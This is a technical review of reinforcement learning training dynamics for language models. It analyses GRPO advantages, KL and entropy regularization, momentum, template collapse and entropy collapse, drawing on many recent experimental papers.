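They prove that all-wrong groups then train the policy on pass@G. Let p be the probability of a right answer and q = 1 − p. Summing π ∇ log π over the wrong answers gives ∇q, so the average of ∇ log π over wrong answers is ∇q/q. A group is all wrong with probability q^G, and every answer in it has an advantage of −1. The average contribution of all-wrong groups to the update is therefore

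−q^G · ∇q/q = q^(G−1) ∇p = (1/G) ∇(1 − q^G)

Since pass@G equals 1 − q^G, the update raises it on average.

The average push towards the right answer is small when p is small, which is when help is most needed. If the right answer has its own logit, the derivative of p with respect to that logit is p(1 − p). With groups of eight, the average push on the logit from all-wrong groups is 0.043 at p = 0.1, 0.009 at p = 0.01 and 0.0001 at p = 0.0001. Individual updates do not shrink in the same way, and each one still moves probability mostly to whatever else the policy already favours, usually another wrong answer. At p = 0 the average push is zero, and only the random walk from a constant negative reward remains.

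Ordinary groups also supply this direction, and the theorem does not show otherwise. If GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, its average update is (1 − 1/G) ∇p, all of it from split groups. Fixed advantages give an average update of 2∇p from all groups together, which is the same direction at a different scale. For a single prompt, GRPO makes occasional large updates when a group splits, and fixed advantages add many noisy updates between them.

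In Nie and colleagues' experiments, fixed advantages appeared to give a much larger improvement with groups of four than with groups of eight. With groups of four, Qwen3.5-9B reached 73.8% on GSM8K with fixed advantages and 28.4% with the usual ones, averaged over seven runs, compared with 25.5% for the untrained model. With groups of eight, the scores were 85.8% and 81.7%.

The starting score of 25.5% is suspiciously low. When Nie and colleagues tested the same untrained model on 200 GSM8K questions with random sampling and a limit of 512 tokens, it got 81.4% right at the first attempt. The main test accepted only answers after a particular marker, so much of the improvement on that test may come from learning the expected answer format. On the 200 questions, the model reached 93.2% with fixed advantages and 85.3% with the usual ones, a gap of 8 points compared with 45 on the main test.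 Zhang and colleagues' model also improved greatly with groups of four under ordinary GRPO, so the near-total failure in Nie and colleagues' runs is not typical.

The gain from fixed advantages did not carry over reliably to harder problems or weaker models either. On MATH-500, with groups of eight, runs with fixed advantages averaged 29.3% and runs with the usual ones averaged 32.3%, over three runs each. The individual runs scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2% with fixed advantages, and between 32% and 33% with the usual ones. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B, trained with fixed advantages and groups of four, was still at its starting GSM8K score of 17.4% after 200 steps.

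A uniform penalty also applies to correct reasoning steps. Yu and colleagues had another language model judge each step of a trained policy's solutions, and it judged 51.5% of the steps in wrong solutions to be correct. Ordinary GRPO penalizes those steps too, but in a split group the right answers may contain similar steps and raise their probability again. An all-wrong group with fixed advantages has no right answers to offset the penalty.

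## What moves the policy when the reward term is silent

*ExTra* (2026) proves that when all responses in a GRPO group get the same reward, the group's reward term is zero for all parameter values, so its gradient stays zero even after other updates have moved the policy. If the loss also includes a KL penalty, that penalty is the only term left for the prompt.

Some training objectives, such as the one in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), have neither a KL term nor an entropy term, so a prompt whose answers all receive the same reward contributes nothing to the update. The policy's answers to that prompt can still change, because the optimizer has momentum and because updates from other prompts change the same weights.

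### The KL penalty and the entropy bonus

For a policy whose parameters are the logits of its answers, the two terms push the logit of answer k by

KL penalty: −β · π(k) · [log(π(k)/π_ref(k)) − KL]

entropy bonus: −α · π(k) · [log π(k) + H]

where β and α are the coefficients, KL is the current divergence from the reference model and H is the policy's entropy. Neither formula contains the reward.

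Suppose the reference model answers "What is 7 × 8?" with 54, 56 and 58 at probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training has changed the policy's probabilities to 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02. About two-thirds of groups of eight sampled answers are now all correct. In those groups, the KL penalty pushes the three logits by β times (+0.11, −0.18, +0.07), and the entropy bonus by α times (+0.10, −0.17, +0.07). Both make the correct answer less likely. With a typical coefficient of 0.001 the pushes are tiny, but the reward term doesn't oppose them until a group includes a wrong answer.

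The KL penalty has no gradient while the policy equals the reference model, so it can only undo changes that something else has made. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO training on 190 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. Those updates should have been very small, since the policy started at the reference model. The paper interprets such problems as mainly holding the policy in place.

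The pull can be much stronger later in training. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that in a second training stage, a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001 rapidly pulled a 7-billion-parameter model back towards its reference, and the model's accuracy on competition problems hardly improved after that. Skywork's developers dropped the penalty. They also removed unanimous groups from each batch, because these add to the KL and entropy terms but not to the reward term. If 59% of groups are unanimous and the loss averages over the whole batch, the regularization terms weigh about 2.4 times as much, relative to the reward term, as they would in a batch of split groups.

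*ARES* (2025) proves that subtracting the KL penalty from each answer's reward, as InstructGPT does, makes GRPO's advantages more variable than adding the penalty to the loss does. When all answers in a group have the same task reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would turn the KL differences into full-sized advantages, however small the penalty coefficient.

An entropy bonus can alter a model's behaviour considerably, and it needs no earlier change to act on. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem while switching parts of the loss on and off, including weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Before this training, the model scored 36.0% on MATH-500.

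| Terms in the loss | Best MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8% |
| Weight decay and KL penalty | 39.0% |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4% |
| Weight decay, KL penalty and entropy bonus | 65.4% |
| Reward term | 71.8% |
| All four | 74.8% |
| All four, with a "correct" answer the model never gives | 64.4% |

In the last row, every answer is wrong and every advantage is zero. The score still rises by 28 points, about as much as with the entropy bonus alone. Each figure is the best of many checkpoints, which probably explains why a run with no loss gains almost four points.

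The entropy bonus can't have taught the model any mathematics. Before training, the model answered one test problem by repeating a stray formatting word and never gave a result. The paper attributes much of the gain from one-example training to better formatting. Pushing probability away from the likeliest tokens may have broken such loops. The effect was smaller and short-lived in other models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 51.0% to 57.2% after four steps, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's from 40.8% to 47.8% after ten.

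### Momentum and shared weights

Adam moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients, called momentum. With the usual setting, each step keeps 90% of the old average, so the momentum halves about every seven steps after the gradient drops to zero. *ANCORA* (2026) estimates that the policy keeps moving in the old direction for about ten steps.

For momentum to move the policy without any reward signal, every group in the batch must lack a signal, because the optimizer tracks momentum per parameter, not per prompt. *ANCORA* considers a task on which one sample in 256 is valid, so 97% of groups of eight have no signal. With 64 such groups in a batch, about 13% of batches would have no signal at all.

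Momentum from earlier batches may have little to do with the gradient from the current answers. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the momentum and the next gradient, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.997 in supervised training and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes setting momentum to zero for most of the model's weights because successive batches have different prompts, answers and rewards. However, *Adam on Local Time* (2024) found that resetting Adam completely at every new PPO batch seriously harmed performance in video-game environments. A complete reset also erases Adam's record of gradient sizes, so the harm may not come from losing momentum.

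Shared weights are a much larger influence. In the one-example experiments, training on a single algebra problem with the full loss raised MATH-500 accuracy to 74.0%, with gains in every topic. The effect can also be harmful. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* describes training on one geometry problem for which the policy could earn the reward by writing the answer without reasoning. Over 58 steps, the average length of its answers to other problems fell from 511 tokens to 46, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. In both experiments, the test problems contributed no gradient. Prompts whose groups are always unanimous don't contribute one either, so training on other prompts can make the policy able to solve them or worse at solving them.

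Answers to the same prompt also affect one another, because their probabilities must sum to 1. *GRPODropout* (2026) analyses an idealized update that multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η · advantage), where η is the step size, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If three answers have probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and advantages +1, −1 and 0, the zero-advantage answer's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.499 at η = 0.1 and to 0.393 at η = 1.

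### Reasoning that varies but ignores the prompt

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAGEN-2* that these leftover forces can do lasting damage. They trained language models as agents that reason and act over several turns, and found that the reasoning often drifted towards stock phrases that would fit any prompt, which they call *template collapse*. Policy entropy does not reveal it, since a model can have many stock phrases to choose from.

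Their analysis divides the diversity of reasoning into two parts. With X for the prompt and Z for the reasoning,

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning over all prompts together. H(Z | X) is the entropy that remains when the prompt is fixed. I(X; Z) is the *mutual information*, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the prompt that produced it.

Suppose training alternates between two prompts, 7 × 8 and 9 × 6. One policy works out 7 × 8 as "7 × 7 plus 7" or "8 × 8 minus 8", equally often. It works out 9 × 6 as "10 × 6 minus 6" or "9 × 5 plus 9". Another policy picks evenly among four sentences such as "Let me break this down step by step", whichever prompt it gets.

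| | Reasoning fits the prompt | Stock sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Total diversity, H(Z) | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Variation within a prompt, H(Z given X) | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Mutual information, I(X; Z) | 0.69 | 0 |

A developer who monitors only the entropy for a given prompt would find the second policy twice as diverse as the first.

Nobody can compute the mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by cross-scoring. They compute the log-probability of each piece of reasoning in a training batch under its own prompt and under every other prompt in the batch. The estimate is the log-probability under its own prompt minus the log of the average probability over all the prompts, divided by the text's length. In the example, "7 × 7 plus 7" has a probability of 0.5 under its own prompt and 0 under the other, which averages 0.25, so the difference is log 0.5 − log 0.25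 = 0.69. A stock sentence has a probability of 0.25 under both prompts, so the difference is zero. A simpler version, retrieval accuracy, measures how often a text is most probable under its own prompt, which would happen 1.6% of the time by chance with 64 prompts.

Cross-scoring needs no second model and no new answers. But it can be misleading, because reasoning that copies the numbers from the prompt and continues with boilerplate would still be easy to match to that prompt.

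In runs without any countermeasure, retrieval accuracy dropped before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. The +0.39 correlation is modest, and some runs used the remedy described below. If that remedy raises both mutual information and success, it will produce a correlation even if neither affects the other.

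Some individual results also don't fit the pattern. When Wang and colleagues selected training data by answer length, the mutual-information score was 0.91, the highest in that comparison, but the model solved only 16% of puzzles. In another setting, the model solved 45%, the most of any setting, with a score of 0.36.

### Gradients at different levels of reward variance

To find the cause of template collapse, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six equal buckets by reward variance and measured the gradient of the reward term and the combined gradient of the regularization terms, KL and entropy, in each. The reward gradient grew steadily from the lowest-variance bucket to the highest, while the regularization gradient was about the same size in all six. So where rewards hardly vary, regularization makes up a larger share of the update. Wang and colleagues' proof that low variance limits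 the reward gradient follows the same logic as Razin and colleagues' theorem.

The paper describes the lowest bucket in two conflicting ways. According to the main text, the reward gradient there nearly vanishes, but according to the caption to the measurements, substantial reward gradients persist and carry almost no useful signal. If the caption is right, sampling noise could be moving the policy as much as regularization does.

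### Training only on prompts with varied rewards

The proposed remedy ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. Like dynamic sampling, this removes groups whose responses all receive the same reward, but it also removes groups whose rewards vary only slightly.

Wang and colleagues tested filtering on four tasks: Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; FrozenLake, which requires crossing a grid without falling into holes; MetaMathQA, a set of math questions; and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows each run's peak success rate in percent, without and then with filtering. The runs used PPO unless the row names another algorithm.

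| Model or algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.3 → 26.2 | 19.5 → 19.5 | 10.0 → 9.8 | 23.0 → 22.3 |
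| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.0 → 23.2 | 36.5 → 38.1 | 80.3 → 87.3 | 56.6 → 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 22.5 → 36.7 | 83.6 → 85.9 | 91.2 → 91.6 | 96.3 → 95.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 24.4 → 43.2 | 84.6 → 84.4 | 86.1 → 89.8 | 99.2 → 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, text input | 53.0 → 59.0 | 16.0 → 69.5 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, image input | 65.0 → 77.0 | 19.5 → 79.0 | – | – |

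Filtering helped in 30 of the 40 comparisons and raised the average in every row. Apart from the last two rows, most of the benefit is in Sokoban, where the mean gain is about 11 points, compared with half a point in Countdown. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper's other comparisons of the same model on Sokoban with the same 90% threshold show gains from 3 to 20 points.

Filtering works best when rewards vary much more on some prompts than on others. In one FrozenLake run the variances were all similar, and filtering lowered performance by five points, presumably because it discarded useful data. Filtering also stopped helping when Wang and colleagues made 80% to 100% of the agent's moves in FrozenLake random, because the rewards then varied mostly by luck.

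### Does regularization cause template collapse?

According to the abstract of *RAGEN-2*, low reward variance weakens the reward gradient, so regularization dominates and erases the differences between prompts. The best evidence for the first step is an experiment that ranked prompts by reward variance and trained four Sokoban runs, each on a different quarter of the ranking.

| Prompts used | Success | Mutual-information score | Entropy |
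|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Training on prompts with varied rewards seems to produce better agents, whose reasoning depends more on the prompt. But all four runs used the same regularization, so the comparison can't show that regularization caused the worse results in the low-variance runs.

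If regularization caused template collapse, more of it should make the collapse worse. Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the KL and entropy terms and found that this changed entropy much more than mutual information. In another comparison, mutual information fell sharply in the run without any intervention but stayed stable in the runs that used KL or entropy regularization as the intervention, which is close to the opposite of what the explanation predicts. They report no run with both terms switched off, which would be the most direct test, especially on the lowest-variance prompts.

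The explanation also has a theoretical problem for the KL penalty. On each prompt, the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model's answers to that prompt, and those answers normally depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues call regularization input-agnostic because it ignores rewards and acts on every prompt. But they prove in their appendix that a policy close enough to the reference model on every prompt keeps nearly the same mutual information.

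Studies that removed the KL penalty found similar results, although they measured other kinds of collapse. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trained models to write database queries, found that entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 without the penalty and only to 0.20 with one that faded out during training. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) varied the penalty on low-entropy tokens. Without it, repetition increased and accuracy on programming problems was 26.6%, compared with 29.4% at a weight of 0.001 and 26.2% at 0.005.

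The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause. It rewards variation within a prompt, whether that variation comes from relevant reasoning or from stock sentences. Mutual information equals H(Z) − H(Z | X), so it falls whenever the bonus raises the variation within prompts, H(Z | X), by more than the total diversity, H(Z). In one result that fits this explanation, Wang and colleagues kept the prompts with the least varied rewards instead of the most varied, and entropy rose from 1.47 to 5.31 while the mutual-information score fell from 0.89 to 0.47. However, entropy did not jump in the lowest-variance run in the table above, and noisy updates could also flatten a policy.

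The measurements therefore show that regularization makes up a larger share of the gradient when rewards barely vary, but not that it causes template collapse.

### How far noise alone can carry the parameters

Sampling noise is the other candidate, and Wang and colleagues prove a simple result about it. Suppose each update adds ηξ to the parameters, where η is the step size and the noise ξ has mean zero, is independent from step to step and has an average squared length of v. After T steps,

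average squared distance from the start = η²Tv

After T steps of pure noise, the squared distance from the start is the sum of the T squared step lengths plus the products of different steps. Those products average zero, so the typical distance grows with the square root of T. If each step has length 0.01, 400 steps of pure noise move the parameters about 0.2 from the start, whereas 400 steps in one direction would move them 4.

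The proof doesn't require independence. The products still average zero if each step's noise has mean zero given everything before it, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives this property for the sampling noise in GRPO. Assuming a constant v is less realistic. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the noise in GRPO to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. The noise shrinks as groups get larger and, like the steps of the two-action random walk, as the policy becomes certain of one answer. This slows the linear growth. A KL penalty also slows it by pulling the policy back. Momentum speeds it up by making successive steps similar, so the products no longer average zero.

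The result requires rewards that vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer, or a PPO value function that predicts a constant reward imperfectly. It does not apply to a batch made up entirely of unanimous GRPO groups, because their reward-driven update is exactly zero, not just zero on average. It also measures distance in parameter space, where the size of a move doesn't reliably indicate how much the model's answers change. Nothing in the proof favours moves towards stock phrases, so noise alone can explain why a policy drifts but not why it arrives at a template.

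## Entropy collapse and the loss of reward differences

Informative rewards usually make a policy more certain, while noise moves it in no particular direction. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. Policy entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and then kept falling towards zero, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. When a policy nearly always gives the same answer, GRPO has few reward differences to learn from.

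### The covariance law

Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a formula for softmax policies. Suppose an update changes the logit of each answer a by a small amount Δz(a). The answer's probability then changes by

Δπ(a) ≈ π(a) · [Δz(a) − mean of Δz]

where the mean weights each answer by its probability. Entropy is −Σ π log π, so it changes by −Σ Δπ(a) · (log π(a) + 1). The 1 drops out because the changes in probability sum to zero, which leaves

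ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) · [Δz(a) − mean of Δz] · log π(a) = −Cov(log π, Δz)

If the logits that rise most belong to answers that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

With step size η and advantages A that average zero, the natural gradient changes each logit by ηA(a), so the entropy changes by ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π, A). The ordinary policy gradient changes each logit by ηπ(a)A(a) on average, so ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π, π · A).

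The example policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.898. The right answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The baseline is the average reward, and the step size is 1. The table shows the average update under the ordinary policy gradient.

| Right answer | Advantages of A, B, C | Changes to the logits | Covariance | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
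| A | +0.4, −0.6, −0.6 | +0.24, −0.18, −0.06 | +0.081 | 0.803 |
| C | −0.1, −0.1, +0.9 | −0.06, −0.03, +0.09 | −0.024 | 0.922 |

Rewarding the likely answer lowers entropy, while rewarding the rare one, C, raises it only temporarily. If the rewards keep favouring C, it eventually becomes the most likely answer, the covariance turns positive, and entropy falls again.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, worked out where the dividing line lies for a single token. Raising one token's logit lowers entropy only if the token's probability is above exp(−H). In the example exp(−0.898) is 0.41, so only A is above the line. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, sort sampled tokens into four cases on the same principle:

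| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In a right answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The bottom right case is the squeezing effect described earlier.

When rewards are constant or random, the covariance averages zero, so the law predicts no trend in entropy to first order. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) derives a second-order term in which the variance of the advantages itself lowers entropy.

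### How well the law fits real training

Tests of the law give very different results depending on how they calculate the covariance. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared successive checkpoints of 11 training runs. The covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, and the median error in the predicted size of the change was 12.7%. Hao and colleagues tested a cruder estimate, which subtracts the batch averages from each sampled token's log-probability and advantage, then multiplies the two. Its correlation with the measured change in token entropy was at most 0.05 in three models. Their own formula, which also uses the entropy at each position, had a correlation of about 0.4.

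The two results are compatible. Yu, Li and Wu used the model's full output distribution and a measured change in logits, so their test mostly confirms that the first-order approximation is accurate. Predicting the change from advantages is harder because a network shares its weights across tokens, so a logit can move for reasons unrelated to that token's own advantage. The law therefore describes the components of a fall in entropy well, but it is less reliable for identifying which tokens cause the fall.

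### Which updates lower entropy

High-probability tokens in right answers are one source of entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) concludes from theory and experiments that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause. Hao and colleagues found that training on right answers alone collapsed entropy quickly, as described earlier.

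In *UloRL*, a Tencent report, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) narrow this down to tokens the model has already mastered. They left out of training every token in a correct answer to which the model already gave a probability of at least 0.99. Entropy then rose over time instead of falling in three Qwen3 models. A single update to such a token changes little because its probability can hardly go higher, so the fall in entropy presumably comes from the large number of these tokens.

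Unlikely tokens in wrong answers are a second source, with fewer but larger contributions. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues measured an average covariance of 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Likely tokens can hardly account for values that high. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, and the largest advantage in a group of eight is 2.65, so a rewarded token could reach 5.65 only if the average log-probability were below −2.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 12%. Language models give most of the tokens they write a much higher probability than that. Yu, Li and Wu's measurements also support this. In nine of their trained models, the most extreme 1% or so of tokens accounted for 70% to 93% of the positive covariance in wrong answers, but only 5% to 13% in right ones. These ranges exclude a failed run and two models in which tied values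 made the 1% cutoff imprecise.

Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two or four gradient steps per batch instead of one. Reusing each batch this way amplified the existing trend in entropy, which fell faster under the usual clipping limits and rose faster under a looser upper limit. The extra steps raised the training reward but added less than a point to average accuracy on the mathematics tests and lowered pass@64.

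Training on less varied data also lowered entropy. Models trained on fewer problems ended with lower entropy, and at the same number of problems, a subset chosen for similarity usually gave lower entropy than a random one. The loss of entropy did not always reduce accuracy, since a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on about 17,000.

### When the average advantage is not zero

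Under the covariance law, the overall level of the advantages has no effect, because adding a constant to all of them does not change the covariance. Two papers from 2026 argue that the level matters in practice.

Decugis and colleagues add a term to the law for training that gives right and wrong answers unequal total weight:

ΔH ≈ η · [(m₊ − m₋) · H − Cov(A, log π)]

Here m₊ and m₋ are the total weights of right and wrong answers. In the experiments, entropy closely followed the balance between the two, and extra weight on right answers sped up the collapse. The formula is less convincing than these measurements because, as written, it implies that extra weight on right answers would raise entropy. Also, if the answers come from the current policy, adding a constant to the advantages has no effect on entropy on average, to first order. The measured effect must then come from something the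 formula leaves out, such as large steps or answers from a slightly different policy.

Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, study one such difference. Software that generates answers often excludes the least likely tokens or samples at a temperature other than 1, while the learning algorithm computes its gradients as if neither had happened. A constant advantage c then pushes the logits, on average, by

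ηc · (μ − π)

where μ is the distribution that the sampler really uses. Suppose the sampler never draws C from the policy above. It draws A and B with probabilities 0.667 and 0.333, so a constant reward of +1 with no baseline pushes the logits by (+0.067, +0.033, −0.1) at a step size of 1. Entropy falls by about 0.026. A constant reward of −1 raises it by about the same amount.

The sign law generalizes this example. If the sampler gives likely tokens more probability than the policy does, a positive constant sharpens the policy and a negative one flattens it. If the sampler is flatter than the policy, as it is at temperatures above 1, both effects reverse.

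GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, but differences in answer length can reintroduce a constant offset in the advantages per token. Suppose a right answer has 500 tokens and an advantage of +1, and a wrong one has 1,500 tokens and an advantage of −1. If every token counts equally, the average advantage per token is −0.5. Long answers fail more often, so this average tends to be negative.

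How training handles answers that exceed the length limit can determine whether entropy rises or falls. In runs with Qwen3.5-2B and a sampler that excluded unlikely tokens, counting these answers as failures gave an average advantage of about −0.08, and entropy rose. Leaving them out of the loss, while still counting them as zeros in the group mean, gave about +0.30, and entropy fell. When the sampler matched the policy, the difference between the two rules was only 3% as large. At a temperature of 1.2, the difference reversed, as the law predicts.

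The effect can make training fail. When over-length answers counted as failures, entropy rose sharply and accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% by step 25 and to zero by step 50. When the learner computed its probabilities only over tokens the sampler could have drawn, accuracy reached 69.2% at step 100. Correcting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities did not help, because it left 98% of the difference between the rules. Of 55 systems and published recipes that disclosed their sampler, seven trained with an uncorrected mismatch.

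### From low entropy to equal rewards

Several papers describe how entropy collapse also removes the training signal. A peaked policy gives similar answers that earn equal rewards, which leaves no advantages that could change the policy. *STARE* (2026) describes how the answers in a group become homogeneous, which limits the number of useful training steps. Hao and colleagues likewise attribute stalled training to advantages that no longer distinguish between answers.

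Good evidence supports the beginning of the loop. Jin and colleagues found that the diversity of answers rose and fell with entropy during training. In the temperature test described earlier, Liu, Liang and colleagues changed the sharpness of sampling directly, and flatter sampling made groups with only right answers much rarer.

The step from similar answers to equal rewards is less certain. Yu, Li and Wu divide the entropy of complete answers into three parts. If p is the chance of a right answer, then

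H(answer) = H(reward) + p · H(answer, if right) + (1 − p) · H(answer, if wrong)

Only the first part affects how often groups are unanimous, because that frequency depends only on p. A policy that converges on one phrasing for its correct answers loses entropy, but its rewards become no more alike.

Token entropy can be very low while rewards still vary. In an extreme case, a policy writes 500 tokens and is certain of all but one. That token has two equally likely values, one leading to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. The policy's average token entropy is 0.0014 nats, but only 0.8% of groups of eight samples have equal rewards. A policy that gives a different wrong answer every time has high entropy, but its rewards are all equal, so they provide no training signal.

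*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) may describe a case of high entropy without a reward signal. When only exact matches earned a reward, and these were rare, entropy ended near its starting value in two of three runs. With partial credit for overlapping words, it fell in five of six. The paper suggests that most groups under the strict reward contained only zeros, but the experiment did not record the reward variance in each group.

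The last step is exact for GRPO, since equal rewards give zero advantages. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual loss and accuracy curves can look stable while this happens, so a developer may not notice. But zero advantages also make the covariance zero, which stops this source of entropy loss, so the loop would hold a policy where it is rather than keep lowering its entropy. The initial collapse does not require unanimous groups, since entropy still fell to near zero when Cui and colleagues removed them from training.

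One of Yu, Li and Wu's runs shows how a policy can get stuck. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% and stayed near zero. Its answers ran to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Most updates around this time had no reward differences. Yu, Li and Wu suggest that near-total failure sustained itself, which fits the last step of the loop. But the failure coincided with runaway answer length, so the run is not evidence that low entropy started it. The full loop is still an inference from links measured in separate studies.

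### Is low entropy harmful?

Cui and colleagues treat entropy as a budget that the policy spends on accuracy. In runs without an entropy bonus or KL penalty, they fitted the relation

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where R is accuracy on validation problems and a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. Reducing entropy from 1 to 0.5 is worth 1.07a, and reducing it from 0.5 to zero is worth another 0.65a. After that there is nothing left to spend, so b − a is the ceiling. From the first 36 steps of training, the curve predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

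That forecast is useful, but it does not show that losing entropy improves accuracy. Entropy falls and accuracy rises during the same run, so a smooth curve could link them even if the fall did not cause the rise. Cui and colleagues note that other training setups show different patterns. They also found no relation between entropy and performance when they controlled entropy directly.

Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting level with an adjustable entropy bonus, and accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, ending above that of the run whose entropy collapsed. Across their models, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a programming test to +0.63 on an instruction-following test.

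Low entropy can help when the policy's most probable answers are usually right. Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises A to 78% and lowers B to 20% and C to 2%. Accuracy improves if A is right and gets worse otherwise, although the calculation uses no reward. Cui and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain gains from methods that minimize entropy. They argue that early in training, a model's confidence tracks correctness well enough that strengthening it is safe. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training runs, similarly describes some low-entropy runs as productive sharpening.

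Sharpening is safe when a model gives right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones, but it gradually weakens this condition. Jin and colleagues' model met the condition before training. GRPO then raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them. A negative entropy bonus, which rewards certainty, made this miscalibration worse, and a positive bonus reduced it. Because the experiment varied the bonus, it is better evidence that sharpening causes miscalibration than a correlation across finished models would be.

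Entropy collapse does the clearest harm when a model gets many attempts at a problem. In Yu, Li and Wu's comparison of six training methods, one called GTPO drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 36.0% to 71.0%, close to GRPO's 71.8%. But its pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, fell from 94.8% to 89.6%, compared with 93.0% for GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the same contrast.

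The number of distinct solution strategies a model keeps tracks pass@64 more closely than entropy does. Methods that kept more of the original model's strategies had higher pass@64, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 1.00 at the two model sizes. These correlations come from six and five models respectively, with one run each. Jin and colleagues found weaker correlations between entropy and pass@64, from 0.13 to 0.59 on five mathematics tests and negative on the other two tests. Decugis and colleagues found no correlation between entropy and pass@100. Losing entropy seems to do harm when it removes some of the model's correct strategies, and average entropy does not show whether a model has lost correct strategies or mistakes.

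### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus is the obvious remedy, but its strength is hard to set. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not outperform the other runs. A KL penalty also stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) also saw entropy collapse under plain GRPO and explode with a direct bonus.

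The adjustable bonus in Jin and colleagues' experiment applies only when entropy is below a target. Its coefficient grows while entropy is below the target and shrinks while entropy is above it. This worked better than a fixed coefficient, though the developer still has to choose the target.

### Looser clipping and limits on covariance

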